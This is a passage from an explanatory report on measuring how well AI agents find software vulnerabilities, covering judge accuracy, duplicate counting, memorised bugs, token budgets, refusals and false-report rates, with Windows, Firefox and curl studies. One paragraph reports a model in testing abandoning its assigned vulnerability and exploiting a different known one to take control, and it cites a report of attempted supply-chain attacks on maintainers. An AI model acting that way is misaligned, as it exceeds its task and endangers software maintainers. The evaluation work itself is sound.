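Claude Opus 5 was almost as good a judge, accepting a false analysis in 4 of 270 queries. With a disassembler, GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse than without it, accepting a false analysis in five queries. Each time, it pointed to a real defect other than the one the analysis described. It also read about 49 times as many input tokens as without the disassembler.

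These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. The 270 queries covered only 30 false analyses, so even with no errors on those 30, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. Kim and colleagues also wrote the false analyses themselves and acknowledge that agents may make different mistakes. An agent that misunderstands a crash might produce a more convincing explanation than a deliberately false one.

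Human reviewers corrected 10 of the judge's 334 verdicts in the main comparison. They corrected 54 of 892 in a second experiment, in which GPT-6 Sol searched the same targets with different disassemblers or with some of its help removed. Nearly all the corrections were about severity or duplicates. In the main comparison, the reviewers overturned only one of 277 decisions to accept a report as valid.

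The judge, GPT-6 Sol, was also a contestant, and it came first with 116 of the 248 bugs. A model may find explanations in its own style more convincing than those of other models. The replay limits this bias, because no explanation can earn credit without a crash. Counting duplicates leaves more room for bias, since a model's score rises each time the judge treats two related reports as separate bugs. Claude Opus 5 judged only the test reports, and reached the same overall verdict as GPT-6 Sol on all but one. Having it judge all 334 competition reports as well would test for bias more directly.

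### Counting each bug once

Bug-finding tools have traditionally recognized duplicates by how the program crashes. Sheng and colleagues give each crash a signature made up of the error type and up to three function names from the call stack. Two crashes with the same signature count as one.

In the photo viewer from the first section, opening a picture and drawing its thumbnail cause crashes with different call stacks, so the one missing check could produce two signatures. Two separate defects might also produce identical signatures if both send bad data to the same copying function.

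Sheng and colleagues accept this because finding the cause of every crash by hand would take too long. To reduce its effect on scores, they credit at most three signatures per task. Without that limit, Claude Opus 4.8's score would rise by about a third and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 12%. On one task Opus 4.8 produced 11 signatures, which could come from 11 bugs or far fewer.

DeepBinary groups reports by cause. Two reports describe the same bug if one minimal fix would stop both crashes. The photo viewer's two crashes count as one bug because adding one comparison to the code stops both.

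Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on 48 reports of ten Windows bugs that Microsoft had already fixed. Grouping each bug's reports by call stack produced 20 groups, twice the number of bugs. Seven of the ten bugs had more than one call stack, and one bug's five reports had four different call stacks. The judge recognized all 48 reports as duplicates in each of three rounds.

The test can reveal only missed merges, because the right answer was always "same bug". A judge that merged everything would also have scored 100%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test distinct bugs with similar crashes. The human review gives some idea of how often the judge is wrong. Across both experiments, reviewers undid 7 of its 97 merges and added 8 that it had missed. These errors roughly cancelled out in the total, but may not for each model.

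Similar bugs are probably common in DeepBinary's results. Three programs that read disk formats account for 186 of the 248 bugs, and programmers who forget a check in one part of such a program may well forget it in others.

Microsoft's later fixes allow another rough comparison. Of GPT-6 Sol's 116 bugs, 70 no longer crashed Windows after nine months of updates, and Kim and colleagues matched each of these to the fix that stopped it. There were only 37 such fixes, so the average fix stopped almost two bugs that the judge had counted separately. Microsoft may have made broader repairs than the minimal fixes the judge assumed, for example by rejecting a damaged disk at the outset instead of correcting each unsafe read. The judge may also have counted some single bugs more than once. It never applies its hypothetical fixes, so the published figures can't show which explanation matters more.

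Where real fixes exist, a grader can use them to identify duplicates. Zhang and colleagues replay each successful attack on versions of the app with and without a particular fix, and credit the attack to that vulnerability if it works only without the fix. They credited their 124 successful runs to 19 vulnerabilities, three of which accounted for 57 of the runs. This method can't be used on a newly found bug until someone has written a fix.

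### Fixes that a model may remember

A bug can be real and distinct but still come from the model's memory. Models learn from public text, including security advisories, patches and discussions of old bugs. If a test uses an old version of a program, a model may recall its bugs without analyzing the code.

OpenAI saw something like this when it tested GPT-6 Astra, as the security company Socket describes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, so it recalled a different known one and used that to take control of the program. In response, OpenAI built a test from vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

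Scores can be much lower on recent bugs. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version covering June to August 2026. Much of that drop could be because the model remembers the older bugs from training, although the newer bugs may also be harder to exploit.

Agents with internet access can look up known bugs without having memorized them. In Lee and colleagues' early runs, Codex opened the exact fix for one Linux bug and downloaded an existing PoC for another. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks with internet access and looser grading, and 106 in the final runs, which were offline and graded more strictly. Because both conditions changed, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference came from looking up answers.

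One way to make sure an agent isn't remembering a known bug is to test it on newly written software. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) describes a benchmark of 19 private programs that specialists spent more than 5,000 hours creating. Agents answer questions about how the programs work rather than look for bugs in them. A bug-finding test built the same way would have to rely on planted bugs or on mistakes the specialists happened to make.

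DeepBinary instead uses real software and checks the dates. The agents search a Windows version from December 2025 without internet access. Kim and colleagues compared the compiled files before and after each later security update, used models to trace the changes back to vulnerabilities, and reviewed the results by hand. This gave them 228 vulnerabilities in the December version that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026, with the date of each fix.

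They then looked for bugs whose fixes were public by the knowledge cutoff of the model that reported them. For the three models without a published cutoff, they used the release date, which is later and so could flag too many bugs but not too few. The check flagged 27 of the 248 findings (11%), including 5 of GPT-6 Sol's 116. A model could have learned about these bugs from their fixes, though it may have found some of them independently.

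For the four models with published training cutoffs, Kim and colleagues also compared fixes released before and after the cutoff. If the models had relied heavily on memory, their findings should have matched the earlier fixes more often. The odds of a match were about the same for both, with an odds ratio of 0.92 for later fixes against earlier ones. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.46 to 1.83, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

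The date check is the more useful of the two because it shows the most that public fixes could have contributed to the total. It doesn't cover what models know about older bugs in the same programs. That knowledge could help them decide where to look, but human specialists rely on it too.

### Bugs still present nine months later

To see which bugs were still unfixed, Kim and colleagues ran the PoCs again on the September 2026 version of Windows. In the main comparison, 110 of the 248 findings still caused a crash. Several models had found some of the same bugs, so the 110 findings came to 70 distinct defects. Findings from the second experiment raised the total to 146, which Kim and colleagues call zero-days.

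This shows that Microsoft's updates hadn't blocked the crashes, but not that Microsoft was unaware of the bugs. Another tester may have already reported one. For example, Lee and colleagues found three bugs that still affected the latest versions of V8 or SpiderMonkey, but the one in SpiderMonkey was a duplicate. A replay can't reveal an earlier report, but maintainers can check their private records for one.

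The surviving bugs were mostly less serious. By the judge's ratings, 82 of the 146 only crash the machine, 43 leak information, and 21 might let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. By September, Microsoft had dealt with most of the serious ones. In the main comparison, only 10 of the 64 findings in the two most serious classes still caused a crash. For 48 of the other 54, Microsoft had repaired the exact defect the agent described. Those bugs no longer counted as zero-days, but the repairs are good independent evidence that they were real.

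The 228 fixes also serve as a partial answer key. Together, the seven models found 58 of the vulnerabilities fixed, about a quarter. Kim and colleagues counted a vulnerability as found if its fix stopped at least one PoC, even when the fix worked at a different point from the reported defect, so the true share may be a little lower.

The answer key contains only bugs that someone else found and Microsoft chose to fix. It leaves out the 70 distinct zero-days from the main comparison, and nobody knows how many bugs both the agents and Microsoft missed. The agents may therefore have found well under a quarter of all the bugs in these programs. Still, unlike a count of new bugs, the answer key shows that the agents missed at least 170 vulnerabilities in the programs they searched.

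### Why replaying a known bug isn't discovery

An agent that is given the location of a bug skips most of the search. Suppose, hypothetically, that a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and that an agent flags 80% of the vulnerable functions it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Given only the 10 vulnerable functions, it finds 8 bugs and raises no false alarms. Given the whole program, it finds the same 8 bugs but also raises about 200 false alarms and has to read a thousand times as many functions. Any test that starts the agent at the right function leaves out these false alarms and the extra reading.

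Real agents also find fewer bugs when they have to choose where to look. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. Given only the address of each application, the best agent exploited 16.1% of the vulnerabilities. More concrete hints raised this to 33.0%. The benchmark's hints name the vulnerable pages and, at the most helpful level, the type of flaw on each.

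A model can read the faulty code and still not report the bug. For 77 of the 110 findings that still crashed Windows in September, at least one other model had examined the faulty function by the same point in its token budget but never reported a bug there. In one case, only GLM 5.3 reported the bug, after about 600,000 output tokens, although the other six models had all looked at the function within their first 58,000. A replay test that directed all seven models to that function would have given the other six a large part of the answer.

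The argument over a bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, depends on this distinction. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a flaw there that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Niels Provos, who had added the faulty code in 1998, then tried to show that cheaper models could do the same with a good scaffold. He describes running his system on the old code in a post on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug but didn't produce a PoC. Provos then guided Claude Opus 4.6 by hand until it found the exact input needed to trigger the bug and crashed a virtual machine.

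These models could recognize and trigger the bug once someone had chosen the code for them, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have picked out that code from the rest of OpenBSD, or how many false leads they would have followed. Provos's later results are better evidence for his claim. After improving the system, he used it on current software and found previously unreported bugs in four widely used open-source projects, though he still had to help with some of the final testing.

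Some searches fall between replay and open-ended discovery. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes a system that takes known vulnerabilities, works out the pattern behind each one and looks for similar mistakes in other code. The security firm Trail of Bits found many additional problems this way. The bugs can be new, but the system is told what kind of mistake to look for, so its results don't measure how often it would find unfamiliar kinds.

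## How many more bugs a larger budget finds

A grader that can identify real, distinct bugs can also record how many tokens the agent had used when it found each one. Plotting the running total of unique bugs against tokens used gives a yield curve. Its slope is the marginal yield, the number of new bugs found with the next million tokens.

Suppose one agent finds 30 bugs in its first million tokens and 2 in its second, while another finds 16 in each. Both average 16 bugs per million tokens, but anyone deciding whether to spend a third million should expect far more bugs from the second agent, because its rate hasn't dropped.

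### Seven models with the same budget

Kim and colleagues recorded yield curves in DeepBinary, their Windows benchmark. The scaffold kept every agent working until it had used its 3 million output tokens, so no agent could lower its cost by stopping early. The 84 campaigns, one for each pairing of seven models and 12 targets, took 2,030 agent-hours and cost about $26,000 in tokens at list prices. The dollar figure excludes the virtual machines, the judge and some token use that the agents didn't record.

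The models differed widely in their shares of the 334 reports and 248 unique bugs. In this table, precision is the fraction of reports that are unique bugs, so a duplicate lowers it as much as an invalid report does.

| Model | Reports | Unique bugs | Precision | Cost | Cost per unique bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 138 | 116 | 84% | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 56 | 86% | $9,788 | $175 |
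| Grok 4.7 | 42 | 25 | 60% | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 19 | 79% | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 15 | 47% | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 13 | 50% | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 4 | 57% | $92 | $23 |

All seven models had the same output limit, but the most expensive search cost over 100 times as much as the cheapest. Cost per bug depends on the provider's prices as well as the model's skill, and it can make a cheap model look good even if it finds very little. GPT-6 Luna cost $23 per bug, less than GPT-6 Sol, but it found only four bugs, and none in the last million tokens of any campaign. Running it longer would probably not find another 112 bugs at that price.

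The costs include those of 35 campaigns that found nothing. Sol was the only model to find a bug in all 12 targets, but its lead over Claude Opus 5 came from the three programs that read disk formats. Sol found 99 bugs in those programs and Claude Opus 5 found 39. Each model found 17 in the other nine targets, so the two would have tied on a benchmark without those three programs.

A bug count also hides how serious the bugs are. Kim and colleagues valued each bug at Microsoft's maximum bounty for its type, from $500 for one that only crashes the machine to $8,000 for one that gives a local user higher privileges. By this estimate, DeepSeek's 19 bugs were worth $68,000 and Grok's 25 were worth $57,500, although DeepSeek's search cost a twentieth as much as Grok's.

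### When further search mostly produces noise

Some models kept finding many new bugs as the budget grew, while others found few. Each model ran 12 campaigns, so an interval of a million output tokens per campaign covers 12 million tokens. In three successive intervals, Sol found 51, 22 and 43 bugs, DeepSeek found 10, 7 and 2, and Grok found 18, 6 and 1. Opus found 14 of its 56 bugs in the last interval. Kimi found 8 of its 15 there, so a low total doesn't always mean that a model has run out of bugs it can find.

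Grok's precision fell along with its yield:

| Output tokens per campaign | Grok's reports | Unique bugs | Precision in this interval | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First million | 18 | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Second million | 12 | 6 | 50% | 80% |
| Third million | 12 | 1 | 8% | 60% |

In the third interval, someone would have had to read 12 reports to find one new bug. Grok's overall precision of 60% doesn't show this because it includes the 18 good reports from the start. DeepSeek's precision fell similarly, from 100% to 88% to 33%, though its overall precision was 79%.

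Average precision can thus stay fairly high long after most new reports have become noise. To notice this, the person running the search has to check reports as they arrive and track marginal precision, the share of the latest reports that are new bugs. This figure is rough when there are few reports, but a drop from 18 out of 18 to 1 out of 12 is much too large to be chance.

The cost of each additional bug can rise just as sharply. If Grok spent evenly over the three intervals, its last bug cost about $1,370, compared with an average of $165 per bug. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's last two bugs cost about $35 each, still slightly less than Sol's average. But they came with four reports that contained nothing new, so whether the two bugs were good value depends on the cost of checking those reports.

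Stopping a search as soon as the marginal yield falls can also be a mistake. Sol's fell by more than half in the second interval, but a search stopped there would have missed 43 bugs.

Most of the reports from Sol and Opus that added no unique bug were valid duplicates (20 of 31), while most of those from the other five models failed the checks (47 of 55). Ten of the 47 failed because Kimi's proofs of concept took too long to build.

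### From experiments to bugs

To see why the models' yields differ so much, Kim and colleagues split each model's bug count into three factors. They count an experiment whenever the agent runs a command on the test machine or attaches a disk image it has crafted. The number of unique bugs U is then

U = R × (h / 100) × (y / 100)

where R is the number of experiments, h is the number of crashes per 100 experiments and y is the number of unique bugs per 100 crashes. The formula is true by definition, because the experiments and crashes cancel out, but it helps to locate a model's weakness.

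| Model | Experiments | Crashes per 100 experiments | Unique bugs per 100 crashes | Unique bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 13,283 | 3.2 | 27 | 116 |
| Grok 4.7 | about 1,400 | 4.0 | 45 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | about 12,600 | 0.6 | 17 | 13 |

Sol's 13,283 experiments led to about 116 bugs (13,283 × 0.032 × 0.27, allowing for rounding), and Grok's 1,400 led to about 25 (1,400 × 0.040 × 0.45). The two searches cost roughly the same. Grok had the better rate at both steps but found far fewer bugs because it ran only about a tenth as many experiments. It used 65% of its tool calls to analyze code and 7% for the test machine and debugger combined.

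Grok's rates may be high because it tested only its most promising ideas. If so, further experiments would succeed less often, and testing more ideas would help less than you'd expect from its current rates.

GLM ran nearly as many experiments as Sol but caused only 76 crashes, against Sol's 431. Kimi caused 129, more than twice as many as Grok, but reported only 12 unique bugs per 100 crashes. After first reading a faulty function, Kimi typically wrote another 931,000 output tokens before reporting the bug, compared with between 127,000 and 228,000 for Sol, Opus, Grok and DeepSeek. That delay may be why Kimi found so many of its bugs late.

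Opus and Sol caused crashes at the same rate, 3.2 per 100 experiments. But Opus wrote about 6,500 output tokens per experiment and Sol wrote 2,700, so the same budget covered fewer than half as many experiments with Opus.

These rates partly depend on how the agent works. Splitting one test into several commands lowers the crash rate, and repeatedly triggering the same crash while studying it lowers the number of bugs per crash.

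Agents that read more code didn't tend to find more bugs. Across the 84 campaigns, the rank correlation between the number of functions an agent read and the number of bugs it found was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match exactly. The correlation between experiments run and bugs found was weak, at 0.29.

The agents were already fairly good at choosing where to look. On average they read only 9 to 27% of a target's functions, but they read 47 to 89% of the 154 functions in which at least one model had located a bug. Their results depended more on what they did after reading a function. GLM read 113 of those 154 functions and reported bugs in 13, while Opus read 90 and reported bugs in 52.

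The correlation combines very different programs, so reading more functions could still help within a single program. The seven models together found 14 bugs in the core of Windows, which has about 35,000 functions, and 51 in the main file system driver, which has about 4,500. The records of functions read were also incomplete for 12 campaigns.

### Better tools helped late in the search

Kim and colleagues ran another 120 campaigns with Sol to test its tools, at a cost of about $27,500. They limited each campaign to 2 million output tokens and compared three disassemblers (Ghidra, IDA Pro and Binary Ninja) in three runs each, with each run covering all 12 targets. In another run they removed the symbols, which are the names of functions and data that Microsoft publishes for debugging. In another they removed Ghidra but left the debugger, which can still display a program's instructions.

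| Tools | Runs | Unique bugs per run | Experiments per campaign | Crashes per 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 3 | 70 | 774 | 2.7 |
| IDA Pro | 3 | 85 | 741 | 3.1 |
| Binary Ninja | 3 | 87 | 696 | 2.9 |
| Ghidra without symbols | 1 | 44 | 936 | 1.4 |
| No disassembler | 1 | 23 | 1,011 | 1.0 |

After the first million tokens per campaign, Sol averaged 46 bugs with Ghidra, 46 with IDA Pro and 41 with Binary Ninja. Only in the second million did it find more bugs with IDA Pro and Binary Ninja than with Ghidra, so a test with half the budget would have missed their advantage.

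Ghidra's output may be harder to interpret. In a comparison of 3,873 functions, it named the piece of data involved in 2% of the memory accesses examined, against 14% for IDA Pro and 9% for Binary Ninja. Every run with IDA Pro or Binary Ninja found more bugs than any run with Ghidra, but the advantage isn't certain. About two thirds of each gain came from two targets, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for the choice of targets, the 95% interval for each gain included no difference.

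Removing the symbols reduced the yield by 37%, and removing the disassembler reduced it by 67%. In both cases Sol ran more experiments, but fewer of them caused a crash. The loss from removing symbols was entirely in the file system drivers. Without a disassembler, Sol found nothing in half of the targets, and in the others it typically used 651,000 output tokens to produce its first valid report, instead of 160,000.

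Sol's precision was higher when it had worse tools. It was 84% in the main comparison, 92% without symbols and 100% without a disassembler, where all 23 reports were unique bugs. Ranking these searches by precision alone would put the one without a disassembler first, although it found the fewest bugs.

### How much depends on luck

Each model searched each target only once in the main comparison, so some of the differences may be luck. The tool experiments give some idea of how much Sol's totals vary by chance. With each disassembler, the highest and lowest of Sol's three totals differed by at most 21% of their average. Variation of that size can't explain Sol's lead over Opus of 116 bugs to 56.

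Kim and colleagues didn't measure the variation for the other models. Small totals usually vary more in proportion to their size. If bugs turned up independently, a total of 15 would typically vary by about 4 in either direction. That would make Kimi's 15 and GLM's 13 too close to rank.

The early slowdown in Sol's curve seems to be typical of its runs. Its three Ghidra runs, one of which reused the campaigns from the main comparison, averaged 46 bugs in the first million tokens per campaign and 24 more in the second. The count of 43 bugs in the third million is less reliable because the tool experiments stopped at 2 million, so it comes from a single set of 12 campaigns.

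Runs with similar totals can also find different bugs. Of the 146 distinct zero-days found across the main comparison and the tool experiments, 76 appeared only in the tool experiments, and 58 of those appeared in just one run. In the main comparison, only 16 of the other 70 were found by more than one model. Someone with money left over might therefore do better to start a new run or switch to another model than to extend the current run, but the study didn't compare these options at equal cost.

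A smaller budget may be enough to rank models. Sol, Opus, Grok and DeepSeek were already in their final order after the first million tokens per campaign. At that point all seven models had cost $8,400 in total, compared with $26,000 by the end.

Kim and colleagues report that OpenAI has since used DeepBinary to evaluate its GPT-6.2 models, which came out in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models do better on demanding tasks while writing fewer output tokens. With a fixed output limit, a model that writes less can run more experiments, so it may find more bugs even if its crash rate stays the same. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 22 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench. That test starts from known vulnerabilities, so the gain doesn't measure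 how many more new bugs the model would find.

### Ten times the money for business-logic flaws

DeepBinary only counts bugs that crash Windows. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger budgets on business-logic vulnerabilities, in which an application allows something its own rules should forbid. For example, Graylog, a program for managing logs, let ordinary users create access keys for their own accounts. The vulnerable version checked that the user had this permission but not whose account the key was for, so an ordinary user could create a key for an administrator's account. The request looked normal and the program reported success.

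Yang and colleagues' benchmark, AnonVul, contains 132 such flaws in real applications, all disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. They removed product names, version numbers and other clues so that models couldn't easily recognize the software. Hidden monitors record whether the agent has achieved the forbidden effect. Each agent tries every task twice, once with only the running application and once with its source code as well, and each attempt is limited to 20 minutes and $5.

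Six agents made 1,584 attempts and succeeded in 231, or 14.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 23.1%. Access to source code raised the combined success rate from 11.1% to 18.1%. Of the 132 tasks, 69 were not solved by any agent. The monitors count only the listed flaw, so these rates leave out any other real flaws the agents found.

Yang and colleagues then chose ten of the unsolved tasks and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. They added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 160 attempts in all, eight succeeded, 131 failed, and the providers' safeguards blocked 21. The 160 attempts could have cost up to $8,000, about the same as the maximum for all 1,584 attempts in the main test.

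The larger budget explains at most three of the eight successes. Of the 139 attempts that ran, only those three succeeded after using more than the old limits of 20 minutes and $5. The other five successes finished within the old limits, so a stronger model or a lucky second try must explain them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't in the main test, produced four of the eight.

This result applies to very hard tasks, which all six original agents had already failed. A larger budget might help more on tasks that an agent solves some of the time. To isolate the effect of the budget, the researchers would also have to rerun the same agents under the old limits, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds without a larger budget.

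The agents often used the extra time to keep testing the wrong idea. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol spent an hour and $27.62 on password resets, login sessions and two-factor authentication without finding the flaw. On another, it tried 10,000 ID numbers and ran out of time without submitting anything. These cases fit the failures in the main test. The most common problem there, in 34.6% of failed attempts, was that the agent did not work out which rule the application should enforce.

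Agents did much better when they were told what the software was. On 20 tasks chosen for a mix of earlier successes and failures, restoring the product names and versions raised the success rate from 21.3% to 40.8%. Sixty-four attempts changed from failure to success, but 17 changed from success to failure. One agent recognized the software and spent its whole run pursuing old, unrelated vulnerabilities in it.

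On AnonVul, Kimi K2.6 also combined high precision with a low yield. It submitted a finding in only 6.4% of its attempts and solved 5.7% of the tasks, but 88% of its findings were correct, by far the highest share Yang and colleagues report. Opus 4.8 solved about four times as many tasks, although only 48% of its submissions were correct.

### When a model refuses

All 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra ended in a refusal, and safeguards also blocked one attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. Yang and colleagues left Astra out of their ranking and reported blocked attempts separately. Counting refusals as failures would have given Astra a score of zero and lowered the overall success rate only slightly, from 5.8% to 5.0%.

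A score of zero would badly understate Astra's abilities. OpenAI describes it as "significantly more token efficient" than GPT-5.6 Sol at cybersecurity work and better at identifying vulnerabilities. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra broke into a simulated company network in which nobody had planted a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the safeguards were off, so the results don't reflect how the model performs with them on.

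It is useful to measure both a model's ability, with safeguards off, and what an ordinary customer would get, with them on, but a study has to state which it measured. Results can also depend on who is using the model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates, and that OpenAI was offering vetted ones a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a separate model trained to find and validate vulnerabilities within limits that researchers set.

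Refusals can also change between versions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI adjusted when the GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that the models were easier to trick into unsafe answers. A newer model could score lower on a bug-finding test because it refuses more often, even if it is better at finding bugs.

A complete refusal is easy to see in the results, but in a long campaign a model might search the code and decline to build only some of the PoCs. That would reduce its crashes and therefore its yield. Kim and colleagues report no refusal counts for DeepBinary, so readers can't tell from the yield curves whether any missed bugs were due to such refusals or to a failure to find them.

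## What counts as a false report

Studies can publish different precision figures because they count different reports as correct. DeepBinary's overall precision was 74% counting only unique bugs, but it would be 83% if valid duplicates also counted as correct. Anthropic counts duplicates as correct in the rate it publishes for its own searches, so that rate isn't directly comparable to DeepBinary's 74%.

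### How a report can fail

A report can be wrong about the code, or correct but of little use to the maintainers. A project's threat model is the maintainers' view of which attackers and attacks the project should defend against. Suppose the makers of the photo viewer from the first section receive 100 reports from an AI search and sort them as follows.

| What the maintainers conclude | Example | Reports |
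|---|---|---|
| The code or crash doesn't exist | The report quotes a function that isn't in the viewer | 4 |
| The code exists but has no fault | Another part of the viewer already rejects long captions | 10 |
| The bug is real but doesn't affect security | A wrong zoom setting blurs the picture | 22 |
| The flaw is outside the threat model | The attack needs someone who already controls the computer | 8 |
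| The report repeats another one | The thumbnail view crashes because of the same missing check | 12 |
| The maintainers already knew of the flaw or had fixed it | The newest version checks the caption's length | 6 |
| The flaw is a new, distinct vulnerability | A stranger can email a picture that overwrites memory | 38 |

Even the last 38 reports can be partly wrong. Suppose 15 of them exaggerate the severity, for example by rating a flaw critical when it can only crash the viewer.

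A report about code that doesn't exist is worthless, but the maintainers may be glad to fix the zoom setting. The precision of the batch therefore depends on which of these failures the evaluator counts as false reports. In the table below, the repeated and already known reports all concern vulnerabilities that the maintainers accept.

| What counts as correct | Correct reports out of 100 |
|---|---|
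| Any real defect | 86 |
| Any security flaw, even one that is repeated, known or outside the threat model | 64 |
| An accepted vulnerability, even if repeated or known | 56 |
| A new, distinct vulnerability | 38 |
| A new, distinct vulnerability with the right severity | 23 |

The choice of denominator can change the result just as much. If the system produced 400 candidates and filtered out 300 before reporting, the 38 new vulnerabilities are 38% of the reports but only 9.5% of the candidates. Pesoli and colleagues divide by candidates in their cost model because somebody has to pay for checking them. An evaluator who merges the 12 repeated reports before dividing would get 38 out of 88, or 43%.

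Checking only some of the reports can also distort the measured share that describe real defects. If reviewers check the 30 reports that the model rated most serious and find that 28 describe real defects, they get 93%, although the share for the whole batch is 86%.

The term "false positive rate" also has two meanings. In statistics it means the share of sound items that a test wrongly flags, but people who discuss bug reports often mean the share of reports that are wrong. In the earlier example of a program with 10,000 functions, the agent wrongly flagged only 2% of the sound functions, but 96% of its reports were wrong because so few functions were vulnerable.

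### A hundred runs on the same code

A May 2025 experiment illustrates false reports from a model that could read code but not test its ideas. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes how a security researcher used OpenAI's o3 to examine ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found a flaw there by hand, where ksmbd could keep using memory after releasing it, and he wanted to know how often o3 would find the same flaw.

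Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, or 27,000 tokens, chosen to include everything needed to understand the flaw. He told the model to look for this general type of mistake and to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. He ran the same query 100 times. By his count, o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, concluded in 66 that there was no bug, and produced 28 false reports. These add up to 102, a discrepancy he doesn't explain. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

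The model made a false report in roughly 28% of its runs. Most runs produced no report, so about 78% of the reports it did make were false, a precision of 22%. This happened even though the model was told to avoid false reports, but Heelan hadn't tested whether that instruction helped.

He then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and ran the model another 100 times. It found the flaw in only one of those runs. The longer input contained the same faulty code as before, so the extra code seems to have made the flaw harder to find.

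If each run is independent, a success rate of 8% means that a 90% chance of finding the flaw takes 28 runs, which would also produce about 8 false reports. At 1%, the rate for the longer code, it would take 230 runs. Because each run is also longer, the total input would be about 30 times as large. The 1% comes from a single success, so these figures for the longer code are very rough.

While reading the output of the runs in the longer test that had missed the known flaw, Heelan found a report of a similar but previously unknown one. It was given the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2025-37899. A grader that credited only the known flaw would have counted this report as false. Heelan estimated the ratio of useful reports to noise in the longer test at about 1 to 50, but he didn't publish a count of the false reports.

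Some of the reports on the known flaw also pointed out that Heelan's proposed fix was incomplete. He noticed this only when he reread them, after the new bug had made him aware of the problem. Given how many reports were false, he doubted that he would otherwise have read every one carefully enough to spot it. Low precision can therefore also reduce the yield, if readers overlook correct reports among the false ones.

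### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

By 2026, many reports from AI searches included a working test case, and the most common disagreement was about whether a real bug mattered for security. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files of the Firefox browser's code over two weeks. Anthropic submitted 112 unique reports to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity.

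Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes the other 90 as "other bugs", most of which Mozilla says it has fixed, so they weren't false alarms in the usual sense. Some were failed internal checks, which fuzzing also finds, and others were types of logic errors that fuzzers had missed. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) also describes the 90 as non-security issues. Precision was therefore 20% for vulnerabilities and, by Mozilla's description, 100% for real bugs.

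Three Anthropic researchers checked the first bug before reporting it to Mozilla, and by the time they submitted it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, even when Anthropic was unsure whether a crash affected security. A project that wanted only confirmed vulnerabilities might have regarded the same 112 reports as mostly noise.

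curl, a program and library for transferring data that is built into billions of devices, had a less favorable experience with Mythos Preview. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts how curl's lead developer received a scan of about 178,000 lines of code in May. The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", although only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. It judged another to be an ordinary bug and the remaining three to be false positives, because they concerned limitations that curl's documentation already describes.

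The same scan also listed about 20 bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. Mythos was evidently better at recognizing defects in curl than at judging whether the project would treat them as security problems. However, five vulnerability claims are too few to estimate a false-report rate.

curl was also a difficult target because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes there in the preceding months. Precision tends to fall as a program gets cleaner, even if the agent stays the same. If someone had already repaired half of the vulnerable functions in the 10,000-function example, the agent would flag 4 of them instead of 8 but still about 200 sound ones, and its precision would fall from 4% to 2%.

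A larger batch followed in November. curl had enrolled in OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic introduced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, many with suggested patches, and 23 ordinary bugs that curl has yet to analyze. The maintainers accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities. Three weren't bugs, and Stenberg calls the last one completely wrong. It described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

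| Search | Claimed or possible vulnerabilities | Real bugs | Accepted vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 | 112 | 112 (100%) | 22 (20%) |
| curl, Mythos Preview | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
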